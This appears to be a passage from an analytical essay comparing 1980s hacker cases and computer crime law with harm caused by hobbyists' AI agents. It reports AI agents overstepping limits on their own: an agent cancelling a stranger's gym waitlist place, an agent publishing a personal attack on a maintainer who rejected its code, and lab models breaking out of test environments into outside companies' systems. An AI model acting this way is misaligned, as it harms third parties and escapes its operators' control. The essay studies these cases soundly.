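# What early computer crime law and hacker norms suggest for harm done by hobbyists' AI agents

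## Curious amateurs in the 1980s and hobbyists with AI agents today

Between about 1980 and the late 1990s, the United States passed its main computer crime law and set up emergency teams for attacks on networks. A custom of reporting security flaws privately also developed, as did an informal ethics among people who called themselves hackers. Criminals and spies account for some of that history, but a good deal of it involves amateurs. These were teenagers and students with home computers who entered other people's machines out of curiosity and often meant no harm. Since late 2025, a different sort of amateur has become common, the hobbyist who runs an AI agent. An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions, such as browsing, running code or sending messages, with little or no step-by-step approval. Some hobbyists' agents have hurt people without anyone telling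 them to, and it is unclear how well institutions that developed around curious teenagers can deal with that.

By 1983, the word "hacker" already had two meanings that survive today. *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 1983), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes a hacker as a person who enjoys learning the details of computer systems and stretching what they can do. Goodfellow, a researcher at SRI International, counted himself as one. He admitted that hacking also had an "unsavory faction" who hunted for other people's passwords, and he complained that press coverage of them was giving the rest a bad name.

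### The 414s

An amateur in 1983 needed a computer and a modem, a device that sends data over a telephone line, to get into a distant computer. He could dial a large organisation's machine directly or reach it through a commercial data network such as Telenet, and then had to enter a user name and password. Few people had the equipment. *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), a report by the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials, cites a market researcher's estimate that there were about 600,000 computers in American homes, of which 120,000 to 180,000 had modems.

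The 414s of Milwaukee, Wisconsin, became the best-known amateurs of this kind. *Caught in the Act*, a 1984 article in Enter magazine, reports that most of them had met in a local Explorer Scout troop. They named themselves after the city's telephone area code, imitating street gangs that took their names from the streets they controlled. One member, who called the 414s "a curious group," later described in CNN's *1980s teen computer hacker tells story* how he bought a Heathkit computer in 1982, put it together in a friend's basement and used it to log on to bulletin boards, the dial-up message services where enthusiasts met.

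They got into the Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, Security Pacific Bank in Los Angeles and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. A newspaper report of October 1983, *Invasion of computers proved child's play*, also lists a Canadian cement company. Accounts differ on how many systems they entered. The member who wrote for CNN remembered about a dozen, while Enter's article put the number above 60. The group had no membership list and no plan, so a member might easily not have known about all the others' break-ins.

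Breaking in took very little skill. Manufacturers shipped computers with standard passwords, which they printed in the manuals and expected customers to change. Many customers never did. Creative Computing (1984), a hobbyist magazine, reported that the 414s dialled Telenet computers at random and tried words like "system" and "service". Goodfellow told Congress that the group had allegedly entered one installation with the user name "test" and the password "test". At Los Alamos, the password came from a Digital Equipment Corporation manual. Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member, testified that the group could hardly have got in anywhere without knowing a password, and that a long unknown one might take a computer more than ten years to guess.

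The 414s were mostly looking for computer games. They entered "414" beside their high scores, according to *Nervous System*, a history column by the consultancy BRG. But they also deleted billing records at Sloan-Kettering, allegedly to cover their tracks, and Middleton's *414s* puts the damage at about $1,500. Creative Computing also reported a claim that a 414 had badly damaged data files at the Milwaukee School of Engineering a year earlier and was too young for the state to prosecute.

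### WarGames and the hearings of 1983

The Sloan-Kettering break-in took place on June 3, 1983, the day the film *WarGames* opened in American cinemas. In the film, a high-school student looking for games accidentally connects to a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The press seized on the resemblance. The 414s, or other hackers who got into Los Alamos, had encouraged the comparison by setting up an account there under the name "Joshua", the password in the film.

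President Reagan watched *WarGames* and asked his officials whether such a thing could happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), they answered that the situation was much worse than he thought, because the National Security Agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications and its experts knew that others could do the same to the United States. Kaplan traces NSDD-145, a presidential directive on computer security, to Reagan's question. So the film influenced policy partly through a fear of foreign states that was unrelated to the teenagers in Wisconsin.

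In Congress, on the other hand, a House subcommittee under Representative Dan Glickman called one of the teenagers, Patrick, as its opening witness. The subcommittee held hearings on September 26 and October 17 and 24, and showed a clip from *WarGames*. Goodfellow counted at least 16 video cameras in the room. When a congressman asked Patrick when he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing, he replied, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." The Associated Press (2015) later reported that the agent at the door was 29 and seven months into his career.

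Glickman asked whether intentional, unauthorized access to somebody else's computer was a crime under existing law. "Not necessarily," said Floyd Clarke, an assistant director of the FBI, explaining that entry alone would not be a federal offence if the intruder did no damage and took no information. Several witnesses wanted the law changed. Jimmy McClary, who ran operational security at Los Alamos, compared an intrusion to a joyride in a stolen car and asked for legal protection like that of physical property. He added that people sometimes trespass on land unintentionally, and that the legal system "handles it quite well." He had in mind people who stray onto land themselves, so his remark is harder to apply to someone whose software enters a computer without their intending it.

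The subcommittee was less alarmed by hackers than its choice of opening witness suggests. In its findings, it called employees with authorized access the greatest threat to computers, despite what the media might think, and recommended a national commission. Other members of Congress were already drafting criminal laws. A Los Alamos conference paper, *Attacks on computers* (1984), counts six House bills on computer crime in that session. Congress passed computer crime statutes in 1984 and 1986.

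### How a hobbyist sets up an agent

An AI agent runs a model in a loop, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns text and stops. Other software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it.

Programmers had been using agents of this kind to write code for some time, but OpenClaw spread them among hobbyists. OpenClaw, also known as ClawdBot and Moltbot, is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reports that it was released in November 2025 and adopted rapidly. Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week of opening. One person can run many agents, so this figure is a poor measure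 of how many people were involved, but it does suggest enthusiasm.

To set up an agent, a hobbyist first chooses a model, either a commercial one that he reaches over the internet through a paid account or an open-weight one whose files he can download and run himself. He gives the agent credentials (the passwords and access tokens for his email, chat and other accounts). He then writes its instructions, which OpenClaw keeps in a folder of plain text files, including SOUL.md for the agent's personality and AGENTS.md for its operating rules. Finally, he sets a goal, starts OpenClaw's gateway, a program that connects the model to his chat apps and his machine, and leaves it running.

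Once a hobbyist has set up an agent, it can act without him prompting it. OpenClaw's *Personal assistant setup* explains that, by default, the software runs the agent every 30 minutes and has it read a file of standing tasks. If that file is missing, the agent still runs and the model decides what to do. The guide advises users to turn this feature off until they trust the setup. It also lists what the agent will be able to do, including run commands on the user's machine, read and write files, and send messages.

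How much the agent must ask before acting depends largely on settings that many people will never open. According to OpenClaw's security guidance as of May 2026, for a single trusted user, commands ran on the host computer without approval prompts unless the user tightened the rules. The developers called this a deliberate choice about ease of use and wrote that no "perfectly secure" setup exists. By November the guidance, now titled *Security*, described the defaults as conservative, though its opening examples mostly concern which outsiders can reach the agent, not what the agent may do once it is working. A default instruction file from OpenClaw tells the agent to confirm destructive or irreversible actions that the user did not ask for, but a model can fail to follow that instruction.

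One real case shows how little a person can do before their agent causes harm. *Tech Things*, a post on the blog 12 Grams of Carbon, reproduces the files of a hobbyist whose agent was meant to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software, a lawful and even public-spirited goal. The instruction file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. It also included an invitation to rewrite the file, which the agent did over time. The owner supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. The agent later published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Nothing in the file called for this, although the lines about standing firm may well have contributed.

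Installation has become easier. OpenClaw 2.0, released on August 31, 2026, looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, access keys and local models already on the computer and configures itself to use them. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), described this as a shift from a tool for enthusiasts towards a product for ordinary users. InfoQ also mentioned the simpler setup in its headline, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). The release had 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project.

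### Three situations

Whether it is fair to compare a hobbyist with an AI agent to Neal Patrick depends on who chose the harmful act, which differs across three situations.

- A person enters a system on purpose but means no harm. The 414s belong here. Patrick and his friends picked the machines and typed the passwords themselves. What they lacked was a wish to do damage.
- A person releases a program that does more than intended. The usual example is the Morris worm of 1988, which a graduate student wrote to spread across the internet and which spread much faster than he meant it to. He wrote the instructions and set them going, but he misjudged what they would do.
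- A person gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent chooses an unlawful means. Suppose a hobbyist asks his agent to find the wiring diagram for a discontinued synthesiser. The agent locates a copy on a repair firm's server, meets a login page, finds the manufacturer's standard password in an online manual, tries it and downloads the file. This is more or less what happened at Los Alamos, except that no person decided to do it. The hobbyist may have been asleep.

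Real cases will not always be this clear. An operator comes closer to deliberate entry if he tells his agent to get the diagram by any means necessary, or if he reads what the agent did and leaves it running. A stranger might also hide instructions in a web page or an email that the agent then obeys, a trick known as prompt injection. In that case the stranger is the obvious wrongdoer, and the hobbyist may be partly a victim.

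### Conditions that the older institutions relied on

Laws, reporting customs and hacker ethics worked as well as they did partly because of certain facts about the people they dealt with. Five of these facts are worth checking against each institution. The list is only an aid to comparison. No court applies it, and a person may well be guilty or liable even when several of the facts don't hold.

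1. The person knew they were crossing a line. Patrick's answer about the FBI seems to count against this, and the subcommittee complained of a belief among hackers that "no harm intended was no harm done." But people who delete records to hide their visit know that they are not supposed to be there. The 414s may have been hazy about whether entry was wrong. They were not hazy about whether they had permission. The owner of the synthesiser agent does not know that there was a login page.

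2. Skill limited the numbers. Goodfellow told Congress that an intruder needed access, skill and information, and he expected the problem to grow dramatically as the technology reached the mass market. The 414s show that the limit was already weak in 1983, when equipment was probably the greater obstacle. An agent supplies much of the skill itself. Krebs on Security reports on an apparently unskilled criminal who used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. He meant to do it, but the same ability is available to an agent whose owner does not.

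3. Investigators could find the person. The FBI traced the 414s in August 1983 through their calls to Sloan-Kettering and Los Alamos. The author of 12 Grams of Carbon argues that OpenClaw leaves "no obvious leverage points" because everything runs on the user's own machine. That goes too far for an agent that relies on a commercial model, since the company supplying the model has an account holder and may have records. It is much nearer the truth for an open-weight model at home.

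4. A community could sanction them. The 414s knew one another from the Scouts and met others on bulletin boards, and older hackers had opinions about how to behave. Some of the pressure was friendly. In 1973, when Goodfellow was a schoolboy breaking into a commercial computer service, two of its managers came to his parents' door and ended up hiring him for the summer to fix the holes he had found. OpenClaw has a community too, but a person can install the software and let it loose without ever speaking to anyone in it.

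5. Harm was slow enough to stop. A teenager typing over a telephone line had to sleep and go to school, and the 414s were at it for months before the FBI arrived, with modest damage to show for it. An agent works through the night. When one began mass-deleting the inbox of a safety director at Meta, she found that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

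## What hobbyists' agents have done without being asked

The Meta director's agent damaged her own inbox, which is not a matter for criminal law. Institutions become involved when a hobbyist's agent harms someone else. Two such cases from 2026, both involving OpenClaw, have enough detail to examine. In one, an agent reportedly took a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list. In the other, the "scientific programming God" agent attacked a volunteer after he rejected its code. The gym case received a great deal of attention, but the evidence for it is weaker.

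### The gym waiting list

An Australian whom the press called Andrew used OpenClaw as a personal assistant. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he thought booking his morning classes was a chore, so he handed the job to the agent. The agent found a way around the gym's limit on how far ahead members could book. Accounts differ on whether this gained him weeks or months of extra booking time.

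Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent was using the booking software's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. The software should have checked that a cancellation request came from the person who held the reservation, but apparently it did not. The agent told Andrew, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" (Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*). It had cancelled that person's place, which moved Andrew up to third.

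Andrew asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it answered that the system's authorisation rules prevented it from adding the person back. The missing check had let the agent cancel a stranger's reservation but not restore it. Andrew then had the agent report the flaw to the software provider. The coverage does not name the gym-goer who lost the place, and that person may never have learned why.

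The case resembles the synthesiser diagram example, except that Andrew was awake and reading. By the time he asked about the waiting list, the agent had already told him that it could book past the gym's limit. Moving someone to the top of a waiting list also moves others down, unless people drop out. One commenter on Schneier's blog wondered why Andrew was alarmed when the agent had done more or less what he asked about. But he had asked whether it was possible, and he might have pictured the agent emailing the gym or watching for cancellations. The early bookings are probably a clearer example of an agent choosing a forbidden method by itself, though they did less obvious harm.

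How much of this happened is uncertain, because the whole story seems to come from Andrew. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, dates the event to April 30, 2026 and lists two reports. One is Andrew's own post on the website of a company called Affinda, where he calls the bot "a practical little automation". The other is an August 10 story by ABC News, the Australian broadcaster. Andrew told ABC that he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion gave this as a reason to doubt him. He appears to have taken the post down, and he declined an interview with the BBC.

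A man who sells AI may gain from a story about how powerful AI is, but it would be odd to invent one in which he benefits from a break-in at his own gym. His messages with the agent don't establish whether the story is true, because a language model can report success when nothing has happened. The booking company's logs would be much better evidence, but the press reports do not cite them.

Later accounts repeated the story with less doubt. Schneier, a well-known writer on security, had used this kind of episode as a hypothetical in his talks and now wrote, "It's happened." The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, presents the story as fact in a summary that the monitor labels as AI-generated. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber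 security, was more careful and attributed the story to ABC. A reader of all three might think that each had investigated the case, but there is still only one witness.

The directorate classed the episode as specification gaming, meaning that an agent achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. It advised individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person approve their actions, especially when those actions might affect other users. Requiring approval would have helped Andrew, but limiting the agent to low-risk tasks probably wouldn't have, since booking a gym class looks very low-risk beforehand.

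Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the case was "pretty fun" and that any agent software could have done the same. He said the latest models from the top companies would usually refuse. But the AI Incident Database names the model in this case as Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, which is one of those companies. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor at Australian Catholic University, put more of the blame on the booking system, whose flaw existed before any agent found it.

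### MJ Rathbun

The evidence for what MJ Rathbun did is much better, because it acted in public. MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent with its own account on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) dates the account to January 31, 2026 and the incident to February 10–12. The target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts.

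The agent proposed a small change to matplotlib. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, explains that it was responding to an open request labelled "Good first issue", a tag for easy jobs that suit newcomers, and that the change would probably have made the code slightly faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent then posted a link in the same discussion to an article it had written about him after looking him up. The article accused him of bias and "gatekeeping", and he disputes some of its claims.

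Shambaugh answered in a series of posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. In the second, he reported that the agent was still active on GitHub and that nobody had claimed to own it. He had wondered how other AI systems would interpret the attack when they came across it, and within a day a major news outlet had published false information about him that an AI system had apparently made up. In his next post, he identified the outlet as Ars Technica and the false information as invented quotations. The operator of MJ Rathbun had no part in these quotations, but they made the original harm worse and would be hard to undo.

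The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help, said they had neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared, and apologised to Shambaugh. The agent kept running for six days after it published the attack. A notice on its GitHub profile then read that it would "cease all activity indefinitely", and the operator deleted the machines it had run on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

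As a precaution, this operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from the real one) and gave it its own accounts, so it could not have emptied the operator's inbox or read the operator's files. These measures are sensible for anyone running an agent, but they protect only the operator, and the agent could still publish anything about Shambaugh.

The operator also switched the agent between models from several companies, so, as Shambaugh pointed out, "No one company had the full picture of what this AI was doing". Even if every company kept records, each would have a record of only part of the agent's activity, and that part might look harmless. Shambaugh learned what he did about MJ Rathbun's operator because the operator chose to write to him.

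It is harder to establish how far a person steered the attack. The instruction file contains no order to retaliate, but it came from an anonymous person with an obvious interest in appearing not to have given one. Because the agent could rewrite the file and the machines are gone, outsiders can't check which version was in use on the day of the attack, or who wrote which line. Shambaugh at first thought it "entirely possible" that a human had prompted the article or had written retaliation into the instructions. He later put the chance that a human had been posing as the AI at 5%. That estimate doesn't cover the earlier possibilities, which could remain plausible even if posing was very unlikely.

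The six-day delay reflects badly on the operator whether or not they knew about Shambaugh's complaint, which was public almost at once and widely discussed among programmers. If the operator read any of this and left the agent running, they can't rely on having been surprised, and the delay could matter to both criminal intent and a civil claim. If they read none of it, they were barely supervising an agent that could publish under its own name. That seems quite plausible, given how little the operator usually wrote to the agent.

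### Unwanted messages and dating profiles

Two smaller stories date from the same winter. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw in late January and had it send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. He then gave it access to Apple's iMessage. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and spammed other people in his contacts. This looks more like a malfunction than a choice of unlawful means, since the messages did not advance any goal Boyd had set. The account again comes from the operator himself, but he was not promoting OpenClaw, which he called "half-baked".

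In February, the news agency Agence France-Presse reported the other story, which is about MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners. A computer science student had told his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and join sites for agents. He later found that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches. The agency also found a profile that used photographs of a model in Malaysia without the model's consent. The student's case is a fairly clear example of an agent interpreting a loose instruction too broadly, though he was the main person affected. The model's case did more harm to an outsider, but it is less clear that an agent was responsible, because a person may well have picked the photographs.

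### Break-ins during company tests

The gym story is harder to dismiss because another case also suggests that agents break into systems without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for researchers. According to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, were taking a test of hacking ability. They got out of their closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI had not asked them to hack, to look for the answers.

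Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations in three incidents. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm it was working with on the tests, Anthropic had wrongly told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. RMIT University's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* puts OpenAI's total at four organisations. In August, Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, after a configuration error gave it internet access.

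These disclosures show that an agent can get into a real organisation's systems without anyone having chosen that organisation as a target, so what Andrew described was at least possible. They are less useful as a guide to hobbyists, because the operators were companies with engineers and lawyers, the tasks were tests, and Anthropic's models had in effect been told that there was nobody outside to harm. Andrew Kay of Illumio, a security company, called the timing "convenient and concerning". He thought the disclosures were responsible but also served as advertising for the companies' models. Still, companies don't lightly admit to breaking into other firms, and Kay's suspicion is more about how they told the story than whether it was true.

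### An amateur who meant it

An amateur with an agent can also be an ordinary intruder. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, describes one who used commercial agents to get into more than a dozen companies. This amateur has more in common with the criminal who compromised 600 security devices than with Andrew. He intended to break in and used the agents for skill he lacked, so a prosecutor would not need a new legal theory to charge him.

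The case matters here mainly because it is easy to confuse with the others. The words "amateur", "AI agent" and "hacked" appear in both kinds of story. A count based on headlines would group this man with someone who wanted a place in a gym class, and a legislator who relied on that count might write a law aimed at the wrong person.

### How common such harm is

Nobody has a good estimate of how often hobbyists' agents cause unintended harm. By late November 2026, the AI Incident Database listed five incidents involving OpenClaw. Two were deliberate attacks. In one, criminals planted malicious add-ons for OpenClaw users to install, and in the other, hackers with suspected links to China used agents against Taiwanese government systems. The other three involved unintended harm, in the cases of the gym, MJ Rathbun and the Meta director's email. Three is certainly too low, since the list omits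 Boyd's case, which Bloomberg had reported in February.

The entries also need checking. According to the one on MJ Rathbun, the agent attacked Shambaugh after "his GitHub pull request was closed", which makes it sound as though Shambaugh had submitted the code and someone else had rejected it.

A bigger difficulty is that all these cases came to light through the agents or the people running them. Andrew, Boyd, the student and the Meta director publicly described what their own agents had done, and MJ Rathbun posted a link where its victim would see it. In none of these cases did the owner of a computer system notice an intruder and trace it back to a hobbyist. Such intrusions may be rare, or owners may not notice them. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations Claude entered had been unaware of it. Anthropic keeps full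 records of its tests, but it missed the earliest of these break-ins, in April, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look three months later. Most hobbyists have no reason to read their agents' logs (Andrew knew about the waiting list because the agent told him), so they seem unlikely to do better.

Some operators who do find out have more reason to talk than others. Several of the people who came forward work in software or AI, where a good story about a runaway agent does little harm to a career and may help it. Someone outside the industry who discovers that an agent has entered a stranger's system may see only the risk of a lawsuit or a visit from the police. The known cases could therefore be a small fraction of the total, and more colourful than the typical case.

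The closest thing to a measured rate comes from Anthropic, which, according to figures quoted by Willison, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached an outside organisation, four of them involving the same one. That is about one run in 23,500. The figure is useful because it has a denominator, which press reports never give, but it can't be applied to hobbyists' agents. Many of the test runs may have had no working internet connection, in which case the rate among those that did was higher. On the other hand, an agent tidying a calendar has far less reason to break into anything than one taking a difficult test.

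Hobbyists' agents run so often that even a very low incident rate per run could produce incidents regularly. On OpenClaw's default half-hourly schedule, a thousand agents would pass 141,006 runs in three days. Most of those runs do little or nothing, so multiplying them by Anthropic's rate would not give a reliable forecast.

Better counts would still not show how much a person steered each agent. The evidence is the conversation between operator and agent, the instruction file and the command log, and in the hobbyists' cases it is usually on equipment the operator controls. Andrew showed ABC some of his messages, and MJ Rathbun's operator published a file and deleted the rest. Neither had to release anything, and an operator who had secretly encouraged an agent to misbehave could have released much the same material.

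## The rule against unauthorized access, and who is doing the accessing

Even with all of an operator's logs, a prosecutor would need an offence to charge. In the United States, the obvious charge is unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which punishes people for entering a computer without permission, largely regardless of what they do there. When a hobbyist's agent picks the machine and types the password, a court must determine who entered before it can decide whether the entry was a crime.

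### Why legislators punished entry

Older criminal laws did not fit computer misuse well. Theft involves taking something away from its owner, and an intruder who copies a file leaves the original in place. In *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), the Supreme Court of Virginia overturned the larceny conviction of a graduate student who had used a university's computer without permission, because computer time was not "goods or chattels" that could be stolen. Legislators partly amended the law of theft and criminal damage, but they also borrowed from trespass, which does not require an owner to show that a visitor took or broke anything. Florida made unauthorized access a crime in 1978, and Congress passed a narrower law in October 1984.

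The 1984 statute created three offences, covering national security secrets, financial and credit records, and computers run for the federal government. In its report on the bill, the House Judiciary Committee likened the conduct to "breaking and entering" and distinguished it from crimes in which a computer is merely the instrument, like a gun in a robbery. The committee worried about hackers who trespassed into public and private systems, and it treated the film *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial and access others.

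The offence for government computers still required an intruder to use, change, destroy or disclose information, or to keep others from using the machine, and the Justice Department doubted that it covered someone who merely got in. Congress removed that doubt in 1986, when it rewrote the statute as the CFAA. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that entering a government computer would now be a "simple trespass" offence. The offence for financial records still required the intruder to obtain information, but the committee wrote that merely looking at the data would count. Since it is hard to get into a system without seeing something, this comes close to punishing entry as well.

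The Senate committee's report also discussed the 414s, mostly the harm they could have done. It said they had reached the radiation treatment records of 6,000 patients at Sloan-Kettering and could have altered the doses. The 1986 Act's damage offence covered any interference with medical care, however small the financial loss. In other cases the loss had to reach $1,000, a threshold the committee defended as a way to avoid felony charges over changes that an owner could easily undo. The Act also created an offence of trafficking in passwords, partly in response to the "pirate bulletin boards" where hackers swapped them. The committee seems to have regarded curious teenagers as trespassers who might do terrible harm but were not always felons.

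In 1986 the Act still covered only certain computers, chiefly those of the government and banks, and crimes that involved computers in more than one state. The main expansion came in 1996, when, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Congress extended the Act to any "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce or communication. Congress also extended the offence of obtaining financial records to information of any kind, and in 2008 it dropped a requirement that the intruder's communication cross a state or national border. The law now covers practically every computer with an internet connection.

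The main offence applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison, but the maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for profit or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Since 1994 victims have also been able to sue under the same wording, so a judge who interprets "access" in a lawsuit between two companies is also interpreting a criminal statute.

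### Gold and Schifreen

Britain reached a similar rule through a failed prosecution. In the mid-1980s, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold got into Prestel, an information and messaging service that British Telecom ran over telephone lines. Schifreen had discovered that a user number of all twos worked with the password 1234. They explored the system and eventually reached Prince Philip's mailbox. Parliament had not explicitly made any of this a crime, so prosecutors charged them with forgery.

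The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 made it an offence to create a false instrument, which could be a disc, tape or other device that recorded or stored information. Prosecutors argued that the men had created one in the part of Prestel's memory that received their user number and password. A jury convicted them in 1986, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1987, and the House of Lords agreed in 1988. Prestel kept the details only for the moment it took to check them, then erased them, which the judges did not consider recording or storing. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, added that getting into a data bank by a trick was not a criminal offence, and that Parliament could make it one if it wished.

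Parliament made unauthorized access a crime in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, after a report by the Law Commission, the body that advises on law reform. The commission relied heavily on the cost to owners, who have to check the whole system after discovering an intruder, even if the intruder did no harm. That reason applies equally when the intruder is somebody's AI agent.

Under section 1 of the Act, a person commits an offence if he causes a computer to perform any function with the intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. He does not have to succeed, so a wrong guess at a password can be enough, and he does not need to have a particular computer in mind. The wording avoids some of the difficulty American courts now have in deciding who "accesses" a system, because a person who starts an agent plainly causes a computer to perform a function.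 Whether he is guilty then depends on what he intended and knew.

### What counts as permission

Neither the 1986 Act nor its amendments define "authorization". Most people know roughly what a fence around a farm means, but a web server answers requests from anyone, so its boundary is harder to see. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that courts should look to shared social understandings, as they do with buildings. People understand that they may walk into a shop during opening hours without written permission, but may not enter the back office, even if the door is open.

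Kerr thought that the norms for computers were still unsettled and that judges should help settle them. In his view, a site that publishes a page invites everyone to read it, even if its terms of use forbid some visitors or it puts minor obstacles in their way. Visitors trespass when they get past an authentication gate, such as a password prompt, without permission. By this test, the 414s would have trespassed at every installation where they guessed a password.

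Shared passwords are a harder case, and they matter most for AI agents. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) repeats his 2016 answer that someone given an account holder's password is authorized if and only if they are acting on the account holder's behalf. He draws on a case in which a business owner gave an employee his house key so that the employee could feed his pets. Such a key lets the employee in to feed the pets, but presumably not to hold a party.

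The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, gave site owners more power than this in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power let people see several social networks in one place, and its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook, and that Facebook had withdrawn its own. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw him out despite the friend's permission. But the court did not consider breaking a site's terms of use enough by itself for liability.

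The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His department forbade searches for private purposes, but he was entitled to use the database, so the court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under the court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it, and a bad motive does not turn permitted entry into a crime. A 1986 amendment supports this reading, because it removed a phrase about using access for purposes that the authorization did not cover. The court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too.

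In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered a data company, hiQ, that kept copying public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court doubted that anyone could access a page "without authorization" when the page was open to the public. But it was ruling on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, so it did not settle the question. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the trial court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and that hiQ consented to a $500,000 judgment against it.

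### Amazon v. Perplexity

None of these cases involved software that decides for itself what to click. The first appeal that did concerned Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant, which users can ask to find or buy things on Amazon through their own accounts. Amazon did not want the Assistant on its site. According to HaystackID, a legal technology company, Amazon pressed Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, sent a formal demand on October 31 and sued on November 4.

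Amazon's complaint also alleged that the Assistant was disguised as Google Chrome because it used Chrome's user-agent string, the line of text a browser sends to each site to identify the software. A string of its own would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data they had obtained there. She followed *Power Ventures* and reasoned that Amazon's customers could not give Perplexity a permission that Amazon had withdrawn. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold pending the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

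At the hearing in June, the judges seemed unsure how to treat an AI agent's access. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The August 4 decision avoided that question. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a unanimous panel, started from the definition in *Van Buren*, under which access means entering a computer system or a part of one. He then looked at how the software communicated, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.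 The Assistant then carries these out in the browser. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon, so Perplexity's computers never enter Amazon's. The panel said a brief from EFF, a digital rights group, explained the system most clearly.

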